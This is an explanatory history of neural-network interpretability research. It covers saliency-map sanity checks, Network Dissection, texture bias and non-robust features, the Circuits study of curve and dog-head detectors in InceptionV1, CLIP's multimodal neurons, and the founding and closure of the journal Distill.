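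An atlas is also limited to combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and the averaging hides how they are composed from separate features. Its layout depends on the settings of the mapping algorithm and the grid size. The group tried standard clustering methods but rejected them because the resulting images looked less interpretable. Human judgement of pictures had therefore shaped the method, and a paper from October 2018 had shown that such judgement could be misleading.

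### Saliency maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

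When the weights became random, plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from *guided backpropagation* hardly changed. This method descends from Zeiler and Fergus's projections and discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that involves no training.

The result for input times gradient is relevant to Google's attribution, which uses the same formula on hidden layers. The outline of a bird remained visible in these maps after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remained because the maps multiply the gradient by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are 0, so the product is 0 there and the digit shows up even if the gradient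 is noise. In a hidden layer, a channel with a very high activation could likewise rank near the top with random gradients, so a plausible ranking is weak evidence that the attribution is right.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. When images contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a map of the bird's edges is probably both a reasonable result for a trained network and what a random network produces. Researchers still use the randomisation test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

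### Whether single neurons matter

The best evidence that neurons are meaningful units came from a measurement that did not rely on anyone's reading of a picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled photographs in which people had labelled the pixels with nearly 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels, colours and materials. For each channel, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions M labelled with each concept:

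overlap = |A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|,

where A is the marked region. If a channel marks 100 pixels, the lamp covers 50 and they share 30, the overlap is 30/120, or 0.25. A channel counted as a detector if its overlap over the whole collection exceeded 0.04.

They then tested whether individual neurons matched concepts better than arbitrary directions did. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an earlier classifier, and replaced them with 256 random combinations by rotating the axes. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network classifies equally well. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. This contradicts what Szegedy and others reported in 2013.

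The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, and the method labels each channel with only its best-matching concept, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would count as a detector for one of them. In the last layer, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. These weaknesses apply equally to the rotated axes, so they affect the absolute number of detectors more than the comparison with those axes.

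A neuron can match a concept and still be unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was for one category:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is its average activation for its favourite category and μ₂ its average for all the others. Averages of 3 and 1 give 0.5. They then silenced units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the more selective units mattered less (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. They warned that studying selective units, or finding the best input for a unit, "may be misleading".

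Zhou, Bau and two colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it barely shows in overall accuracy. A unit's selectivity did predict how much its removal damaged the worst-affected category. With 365 categories, some would show a large drop by chance, but chance would not explain why removing the bed unit reduced accuracy for places with beds.

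The reply addresses the strongest reading of the earlier result, and Morcos and colleagues had already pointed out that they measured selectivity for categories rather than features. A wheel detector scores low on their measure because it is useful for recognizing cars, buses and bicycles. Silencing one unit is also a crude test, because removing it has little effect if other units do the same job. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggested that reliance on this method might explain why studies of selective units disagreed.

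### Textures and invisible patterns

A neuron that responds to dogs may be responding only to fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that named one of the two objects, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.2 per cent for InceptionV1 and 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a newer network. ResNet-50's figure was 81 per cent when it was trained on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so the bias towards texture came from the data more than from the network's design.

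This makes it risky to call a neuron a "dog detector" because its pictures look like dogs. But the experiment measured the network's labels, not its neurons, and a network that labels images by texture when texture and shape conflict may still have shape detectors. Texture and shape were also not fully separated, because some of the "textures" were patches of many small objects, such as rows of bottles.

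*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raised the more basic problem that networks might rely on patterns people can't see at all. Let y be an image's label, +1 or −1, and f(x) the value of a feature for image x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *non-robust* if an adversary can remove that advantage with a tiny change δ to each image, so that the average of the smallest possible y·f(x + δ) is no longer positive.

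To test whether such features help with ordinary images, they altered each training photograph imperceptibly until a classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. The new collection looked mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it correctly classified 63.3 per cent of normal CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. When the true label determined the false one, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, the trained network still classified 43.7 per cent correctly.

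They concluded that visualisation methods that favour natural-looking pictures hide features the network uses, and that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people while networks rely on such features. This directly challenged the regularisers used in feature visualisation. However, Gabriel Goh of OpenAI estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that visible features had leaked into the altered images and could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy in the random-label version of the experiment. Goh also showed, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one satisfies the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allowed this, but answered that such mixtures would have failed in the second version of their experiment,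 where the visible part pointed to the wrong label.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed altered images that fooled one network but not others and taught a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds. Some useful patterns are invisible to people, and a full account of a classifier would have to include them. But they don't show that the curve or wheel detectors people can see are illusory.

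### The turn to weights

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers were divided over whether meaningful neurons existed, and that people often lacked the words to distinguish a neuron that detects an object from one that detects a texture correlated with it. Most experiments on both sides had related neurons to images, labels or accuracy, and few had examined how the network computes a neuron's activation.

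The weights can supply that, and no regulariser affects them. They can also help with the question of texture. A fur detector could take similar input from every part of its receptive field, whereas a dog-head detector should have positive weights from eye and snout detectors in particular places.

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights and built tools for doing so. Goh extended the work, described how several neurons are computed, and found a recurring pattern in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised. Nick Cammarata then traced larger circuits through more layers at OpenAI and studied the curve detectors in detail.

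## Reverse-engineering an image classifier, 2020 to 2021

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one at a time. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah's team at OpenAI tried to do this in the Circuits series, which *Distill* also opened to outside contributors. The team explained a few small parts of the network in great detail, but could not explain the rest because many neurons responded to several unrelated things.

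### Three claims modelled on cell theory

In *Zoom In*, which opened the series, Olah and colleagues made three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. This is the *universality* claim.

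Olah's team presented its ideas as three claims, following the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah's team thought strong claims were worth stating even if they might turn out to be wrong, and called its own claims speculative.

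They also used cell biology to answer the complaint that their research was too qualitative. By their account, microscopes had little influence on science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. His drawings were qualitative too, so the comparison shows that qualitative work can matter, though plenty of it has led nowhere.

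Interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn considered such disagreement typical of a field without a shared paradigm. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, and others wanted user studies like the ones the Tübingen group later ran. Olah's team proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. Circuits suit this approach because they are small. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. However, a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole network's behaviour, and the team could only hope to build claims about the network from many claims about circuits.

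This standard fits individual circuits better than it fits the three claims. A prediction about the effect of editing a weight can be wrong, but it is hard to imagine what would refute the claim that people can understand features. A neuron nobody has explained may need more work, and the team described several that seemed mysterious until someone found a simple explanation. They based their belief that most neurons are understandable on thousands of hours of looking at them.

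### The evidence for curve detectors

The team chose curves for their main example because most researchers accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, while many doubted that later layers contain detectors for ears or faces. Curves are a modest step beyond edges, and artificial ones are easy to draw. Ten neurons in layer mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. *Zoom In* gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

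| Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Feature visualisation | Optimised images show curves |
| Photographs | The strongest activations come from curves in the expected orientation, weaker ones from flatter or tilted curves |
| Synthetic images | The neurons respond to drawn curves near their orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one detector's activation fades and the next one's rises |
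| Incoming weights | The weights from earlier line and curve detectors amount to a procedure for detecting curves |
| Outgoing weights | Later detectors for circles, spirals and 3D shapes use the neurons as curve detectors |
| Hand-written weights | Weights that a person sets according to the explanation produce similar neurons |

The team offered these tests as a general toolkit, and none of them is specific to curves. The team borrowed several from neuroscientists, who have long used photographs, drawings and rotated images to study cells in animals' visual systems.

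*Curve Detectors* focused on neuron 379, which activates on 11 per cent of ImageNet image patches. Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves in the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and unrelated images. Nearly all the patches that activated the neuron strongly were curves. But strong activations are so rare that most of the patches he would have labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all.

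To judge how much the rare strong activations mattered, the team weighted each activation by how often it occurred. If a neuron reaches 1,000 for one patch in a thousand and 10 for one patch in ten, each level adds 1 to its average output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of neuron 379's output.

The other 45 per cent is a lot for a neuron that supposedly detects only curves. The team blamed mostly labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had trouble with faint curves because he began to see after-images, and attribution showed subtle curves in many patches he had labelled as unrelated. This attribution goes back only one layer and covers the total before ReLU, so each earlier neuron's share is exact. Still, the team used a picture of what the neuron responded to to overrule a person who had not seen a curve. This weakens the test somewhat, because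 the neuron's failures can be counted as the labeller's mistakes.

Drawings gave clearer results, and the best ones raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The team also drew figures that changed gradually from a sharp angle to a smooth arc, to check whether the neurons respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The neurons responded more strongly to rounder figures. However, they were not robust, since barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

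A plot of the ten detectors' responses also shows two wide gaps and some narrower ones in the orientations they cover, although the team claimed that they cover all orientations. *Double curve* detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly fill these gaps.

### How the weights make a curve

Layer mixed3a, just before mixed3b, has simpler curve detectors. Each one connects to each detector in mixed3b through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights form an arc across the grid, with small negative or zero weights around it. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The later neuron's total before ReLU is

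Σ wₖ(p) · aₖ(p) + b, summed over earlier detectors k and positions p,

so the calculation checks at each point along the arc whether there is a short piece of curve bending the right way.

Suppose the arc crosses five positions in the grid, with weights of 1 from the matching detector and −1 from the opposite one, and a bias of −3. A clear curve that gives the matching detector an activation of 1 at all five positions produces a total of 5 − 3 = 2. A straight line that gives it only 0.5 produces 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. A shape that instead gives the opposite detector an activation of 1 at all five positions produces −5 − 3 = −8, and evidence elsewhere in the grid is unlikely to make up for that. The real detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees away from their preferred orientation, but those in mixed3b do not, probably in large part because of the negative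 weights.

The grids for a detector at another orientation show the same pattern, rotated, so someone who understands one curve detector mostly understands the other nine. Without this symmetry, the team would have had about 50 times as much to explain in a circuit of roughly 50,000 weights.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used the explanation to build their own curve detectors. According to Olah's 2020 talk, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying them from InceptionV1. The team then showed the artificial and natural detectors the same drawn curves. The artificial neurons' activations approximated those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations, though the artificial detectors coped less well with variations in colour and texture.

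The hand-written detector is the strongest of the seven tests, because a vague or mistaken explanation would be unlikely to produce one that works. It shows that the procedure the team described is enough to detect curves in drawings, but InceptionV1 may also use its curve detectors for other things. Those detectors have many small weights with no known purpose, and their tolerance of colour and texture must come from weights that the hand-written version lacked.

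The work was also slow. The team had expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, and at that rate nobody could finish 10,000 neurons. Cammarata and his colleagues replied that they had understood the basics at first glance, from optimised images and photographs, and that most families are as easy to understand at that rough level. But sceptics doubted this kind of rough understanding, and the team had spent months on curves partly to answer them.

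### Dogs facing both ways, and cars among the dogs

Two circuits in *Zoom In* involve whole objects. One spans four layers and recognises dog heads from either side. Some neurons respond to parts of a dog facing left and others to the same parts facing right. The two groups inhibit each other at each step, and a final set of neurons responds to both. Olah and colleagues called this pattern *unioning over cases*.

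A stripped-down version shows the effect of the inhibition. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

L = max(0, l − r), R = max(0, r − l), dog head = L + R.

The last neuron has an activation of 3 when l = 3 and r = 0, or when the two values are swapped, but an activation of 0 when l = r = 3. This resembles the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A simpler circuit that only added up eyes, snouts and fur would respond most strongly to a jumble of parts from both directions.

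The circuit helps address the doubt about whether "dog detectors" detect only fur. In the neurons for a head with a neck, the weights from head detectors are positive only on the side where the head would be. Detecting texture alone wouldn't require that arrangement. When Olah removed the right-facing detector, the network misclassified animals facing right, which supports the explanation. However, the team acknowledged that parts of heads also influence the final neurons through more direct connections that skip the left and right cases, so the explanation covers only some of the input those neurons receive.

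The other circuit begins with the car neuron in mixed4c, which detects wheels and windows. The team expected another car neuron in the next layer but found that the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so these mixed neurons can't be due to a failure to tell the two apart. Olah's team called this mixing *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons. Photographs rarely show a car and a dog together, so a later layer can usually distinguish which is present. This was a hypothesis based on one example, and tests in small networks followed in 2022.

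### Families and larger structures

In the remaining articles, researchers looked for patterns that would reduce the work. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. The first layer contains mostly edge detectors, called Gabor filters, and colour-contrast detectors. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines, and the fifth has detectors for object boundaries, eyes and very small heads.

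Some of the circuits are simple enough to write as logical expressions. One neuron in mixed3a responds to the absence of colour, and nearly all its large weights are negative, so it computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). Looking at a neuron's weights and images together also corrected some labels assigned by the automatic method in *Network Dissection*. That method matched neuron 372 in mixed3b with cats, but the neuron appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

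The classification covers every neuron in these layers but does not explain all of them. The team warned that many of the families were only convenient groupings, and that they had studied some neurons for only a few minutes.

*High-low frequency detectors* were a harder test, because nobody had expected them. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as when a hummingbird's feathers stand out against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) explained how they work by factorising their incoming weights. Two groups of earlier neurons account for most of them, one responding to fine texture and one to coarse. If H(p) and C(p) are the strengths of fine and coarse texture at position p, each detector's total is roughly

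Σ s(p) · (H(p) − C(p)),

where s(p) is positive on one side and negative on the other. Rotating s gives the next detector in the family. The network uses the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind. This answers the worry that researchers can recognise only features they already had in mind.

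Repeated, transformed copies turned out to be common. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, collected examples of neurons that detect the same thing rotated, enlarged, mirrored or in another colour. A function f is *equivariant* to a transformation g if

f(g · x) = g · f(x).

For the curve detectors, this means that if the image is rotated by the angle between one detector's orientation and the next, the next detector activates as strongly as the first did before the rotation. The equation holds only approximately, and some families lack a member.

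Olah and colleagues also tested a prediction by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. They found curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1, and regarded this as confirmation that they had understood the families correctly. The prediction could have failed, because the design guaranteed the rotated copies but did not determine what they would detect. The test would have been stronger if the features had been identified by someone who did not know which ones to expect. The new network also classified images very poorly, because the team had not tuned it.

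The articles included caveats about reading weights. To connect neurons two layers apart, the team often multiplied the weights along each path and ignored the ReLU between them. *Visualizing Weights* showed how this fails for boundary detectors. Let d be how much finer the detail is on the left side of a patch than on the right, and suppose one neuron computes max(0, d) and another max(0, −d). A boundary neuron that adds them has the activation |d|, so it responds to a difference in either direction. Multiplying the weights gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which wrongly implies that d has no influence.

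Two articles described structures larger than circuits. InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into parallel branches, and *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that related neurons gather in the same branch. One branch of mixed3b has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons but all 30 of its curve-related features. If features fell into branches at random, the chance of this would be about 0.2³⁰, or less than 1 in 10²⁰. That branch also has the largest filters, which could favour curves, but the corresponding branch in mixed3a has filters of the same size and specialises in colour.

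The other structure, *weight banding*, looked like a bug when Ludwig Schubert first saw it. In the last convolutional layer of several image classifiers, the weights form horizontal stripes. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) changed one thing at a time to find out why. When they trained on photographs rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When they removed the step that averages over all positions just before the output, the stripes disappeared from two well-known networks but remained in a third, VGG19. The stripes seem to preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise lose, although the VGG19 result means averaging can't be the whole cause.

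Petrov and colleagues ended by arguing that people who really understood neural networks should be able to design better ones, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether interpretability had yet produced any significant success of this kind. Zeiler and Fergus had improved a classifier in 2013 after looking at its first layers. The Circuits team understood far more about individual neurons but could not point to a similar improvement.

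### Neurons for words and pictures

In March 2021, Goh and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which applied some of the same methods to CLIP, a newer OpenAI model. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. In the image network, they found neurons that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had already found cells in the human brain that respond similarly to particular people.

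Finding these neurons led to a way of fooling CLIP. Its finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reported that adding these characters to a photograph of a dog made the model classify it as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* described the model classifying an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI called these *typographic attacks*. Researchers predicted these errors by looking inside the network, as they had with the baseball that made a model classify a whale as a shark in the activation atlases, and anyone could test the predictions with a handwritten note.

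The test compared the image with short captions such as "iPod" and "Granny Smith", none of which described an apple with a note on it. Both answers were partly right, and the attack was much less effective when the captions described the scene better. The result is better evidence that written words strongly influence CLIP's choice of label than that the model mistakes the apple for a phone or music player.

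The study also found neurons with troubling associations, including one for terrorism that responded to images of the Middle East. But it explained much less of the computation than the work on curves had, because the team mostly described what CLIP's neurons respond to and said little about how the weights produce those responses. They couldn't find a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP can often recognise photographs taken there. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to other characters from the films, which could be interpreted as a single broad concept or as several meanings.

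*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later found multimodal neurons in a language model originally trained only on text. Changing these neurons' activations removed concepts from the model's image captions. This is direct evidence that the neurons affect the output, which a list of images that activate them can't provide.

### Why most neurons remained unexplained

In a mid-2020 talk, Olah estimated that 3,000 neurons were well understood, including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, that is roughly 850 of 1,056 neurons, and the other 2,150 or so well-understood neurons would be about a quarter of the nearly 9,000 in later layers. These figures rest on the team's own judgement of what counts as understanding a neuron "quite well", and only a few neurons had gone through all seven tests. Olah also said in the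 talk that no one fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

Later layers are harder to interpret partly because their circuits are deeper and their features more complicated. Polysemantic neurons are a more basic obstacle. If one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which researchers can't consider separately. For example, if the first neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, and the second to cat legs and lorries, a positive weight between them might help detect cats, vehicles or both. It might also link cats to lorries, an unwanted side effect that other weights have to cancel.

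An activation of 2 in a polysemantic neuron could mean a cat or a car, and the two can be distinguished only by looking at other neurons. The problem is worse in InceptionV1's *bottleneck* layers, which compress many channels into a few before the larger filters. Neurons there are often polysemantic, so the team usually bypassed these layers by multiplying together the weights on either side.

The handwritten curve detectors had worked because the neurons in that circuit mostly had one meaning each. For neurons with several meanings, called polysemantic neurons, Olah's team suggested "unfolding" the network into one with pure features, or training networks in which such neurons don't form, but they had no method for either. Olah also raised the possibility of hidden features that a neuron-by-neuron search would miss because each is only a small part of many neurons. The problem persisted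 after the image work, and Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats polysemantic neurons as a main reason why people can't read a model's weights directly.

### Later tests of the three claims

The gaps in the curve family were a good place to look for hidden features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers to look for meaningful directions instead of neurons. Gorton found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps, and also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

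This result supports the first claim as *Zoom In* worded it, since the missing features did correspond to directions, but it counts against the team's usual practice of treating each neuron as a feature. They had studied the curve detectors longer than anything else in the network and considered that layer mostly understood, yet they had still missed members of the family. The 80 per cent figure for early vision is therefore the share of neurons they could explain, and it may be a poor guide to how many features they had found.

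Automatic methods have given the claim about circuits some support. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes removing connections from a network while trying to preserve its response to a category. A median of 5 per cent of the connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score on a measure of how well the circuit could stand in for the original. But pruning first raised the score, to a median peak of 188 per cent of the full network's. A circuit that outscores the full network is not a faithful description of it. The researchers suspected that pathways in the full network inhibit one another, and pruning would remove this part of the computation.

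Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, automated the search differently, starting from a query and repeatedly adding neurons that depend strongly on one another and respond to related concepts. This avoids months of work on each family of neurons, but requiring related concepts could exclude important connections that make no obvious sense to people.

In 2023, Zimmermann and his colleagues tested whether larger and more accurate classifiers have clearer neurons. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they asked people to match images to neurons from nine networks, and found that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. If the newer networks had been easier, the unfinished work on InceptionV1 would have been less important. The study compared only single neurons, so the newer networks might still have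 clearer directions.

The universality claim had the weakest support from the start. Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal": they had seen curve and high-low frequency detectors in several networks, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects. Earlier studies had found correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons can detect different things, as a fur detector and a dog detector would. A later article on high-low frequency detectors reported them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. It also reported that, in three networks other than InceptionV1, the detectors took their input from a group of fine-texture neurons and a group of coarse-texture neurons. This is evidence that the networks share a similar circuit as well as similar responses, but it covers only one family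 of detectors near the input.

In 2020, however, Olah noted that some networks trained to play Atari video games seemed largely to lack meaningful features. Universality may therefore depend on training data as varied as photographs of the natural world.

Five years later, Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, described networks with other architectures as still largely unexplored. ResNet18, unlike InceptionV1, adds each block's output to its input. Longon found many channels in its middle blocks that respond to a feature at different sizes. If different architectures compute the same features in different ways, features could be universal even where circuits are not. Researchers could then reuse a catalogue of features across networks but would have to interpret the weights afresh in each one.

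The boldest form of the claim extends to animals. Biologists already knew of cells that respond to curves, so finding curve detectors in a network did not predict anything new about the brain. But some neuroscientists told Olah's team that high-low frequency detectors might be a feature that researchers found in a network before finding it in an animal. In 2023, Ding and colleagues' *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* reported cells that respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field and to a texture, regardless of its exact position, in the other. In photographs that strongly activated these cells, the border between the two parts tended to coincide with object boundaries where the fineness of detail changes. The cells resemble the detectors in InceptionV1 in what they respond to. Finding out whether the mouse brain also builds them from separate groups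 of fine- and coarse-texture cells would require measuring connections, which is much harder in a mouse than in a network.

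## The journal Distill and the move from OpenAI to Anthropic, 2016 to 2021

Most of the InceptionV1 research described so far appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Chris Olah and Shan Carter founded while they both worked at Google. They published a few articles informally in 2016 and launched the journal in March 2017. They and the other editors suspended it in July 2021. By then Olah had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. His new team kept much of *Distill*'s style but published on its own website, where no outside editor decided what appeared.

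### Research debt

Carter and Olah wanted explanation to count as research. When they announced the journal *Distill*, they complained that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences but none for explanatory work, and that the existing ones couldn't publish interactive diagrams (Carter and Olah, 2017). People who made such diagrams therefore got little academic credit. OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator's research arm backed the journal.

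The founders gave their reasoning two days after the launch, in Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017). Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the mess left by hurried code, which slows everyone down later. Olah and Carter thought researchers created a similar problem when they published results with poor explanations, awkward notation or half-digested ideas. Newcomers then have to study for a long time before they can do their own research, and people tend to admire this effort even though much of it is unnecessary.

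Suppose N researchers want to follow one another's work. Each spends an effort a on explaining their own ideas and b on understanding each colleague's, so the cost per person is roughly

a + bN.

A better explanation takes its author more time but saves time for each reader. If one person in a group of 11 spends ten extra hours on an explanation and saves each reader one hour, the group saves no time overall. In a group of 101, the group saves 90 hours. Olah and Carter believed good researchers explained so little mainly because the author does the extra work while the readers get the benefit. They thought many would gladly explain more if it led to a career. A journal would give these researchers publications to list, and a prize, to which Olah contributed $25,000, would give them recognition.

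### What a web page could do

In another announcement, titled *Distill*, steering committee member Michael Nielsen (2017) hoped that readers would be able to change a model, test a guess and see the result at once. The editors' favourite example was an article by Gabriel Goh on momentum, a version of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one. The article's diagrams let readers change the settings and watch the effect. Goh also found gaps in his own understanding of the mathematics while building them, according to the editors' review of the journal's first year (*Distill*, 2018).

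Some articles linked their diagrams to notebooks, web pages on which readers could run and alter the code. By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3 per cent of those who viewed these articles. Most of them would probably never have installed the software themselves, though opening a notebook does not mean they checked a result. The web format suited interpretability especially well because a claim about a neuron usually depends on many images, and a web page can let readers choose from hundreds instead of the few that authors can fit in a PDF.

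The editors of *Distill* managed its articles much like software projects, keeping each one on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone could follow its revisions, read the reviews and propose corrections. In its first year or so, the journal had over a million readers, and its papers averaged 23 citations. The editors admitted that this average was flattering, since a journal with only 12 papers can more easily publish mostly influential ones.

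### The Circuits thread

By 2018 the editors also worried that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back results until they were polished. In 2020 they introduced the *thread*, an experiment in publishing work earlier, which they described as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. Olah's team used the first one for its work on InceptionV1, since a single circuit or a small family of neurons was too narrow a subject for an ordinary machine learning paper.

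The thread would gain new articles over time, and the editors invited experts in neighbouring fields to add criticism. Anyone could join the project's Slack chat channel to suggest an article or ask for a small project to start on. The thread's previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed.

By mid-2020 the channel had over 300 members. Olah counted about 20 active participants and about ten researchers from several institutions who were working on circuits. Few of them became authors. The thread credits nine people for its nine articles, including Olah and the four colleagues he listed as his team at OpenAI. *Distill* promised critical comments from experts, but the thread's contents page lists only the research articles, and the open channel led to little published disagreement.

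### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break that they said might become indefinite, and the journal never resumed. Olah, Nick Cammarata and two others drafted the explanation in *Distill* (2021).

The editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and several had burnt out. They had spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and writing in some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. In 2018 they recognised the problem, estimating that they spent up to 80 hours helping with an article, and changed their review process. They mentored authors less after that, but fatigue also slowed their reviews, and Distill became much like an ordinary journal for authors.

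Mentoring also conflicted with judging, because an editor who had championed an article for weeks then had to accept or reject it. Some authors offered their editor co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently.

Critics also accused *Distill* of promoting its own editors. They had some grounds, since Olah or Carter was an author of three of the five papers listed in ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*. The editors replied that few people had both scientific and design skills, and that someone at arm's length handled editors' submissions. Even so, they had kept several of their own articles out of the journal to avoid the criticism, although they thought readers would have valued them.

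Finally, the editors no longer believed in the theory behind the journal. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones didn't change their minds because a journal had published it. They now thought that authors needed time and design skills more than a place to publish. They had no data for this impression and were exhausted by the work, but their view deserves some weight because they had spent four years hoping for the opposite.

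### Publishing without a journal

The editors concluded that most authors should self-publish, but acknowledged that this would mean losing some benefits of peer review. Review can catch errors and save readers from papers that aren't worth their time. It gives junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere and makes rival groups answer one another's criticism. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper may also judge it more fairly.

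The editors doubted that journals did these things well enough to be worthwhile. Most papers have only a handful of readers, often the same people a journal would ask to review them. In the editors' experience, colleagues whom authors consulted informally gave faster and more helpful feedback than official reviewers. They had also found that reviewers worked far harder when a paper was controversial and their comments would count as contributions in their own right.

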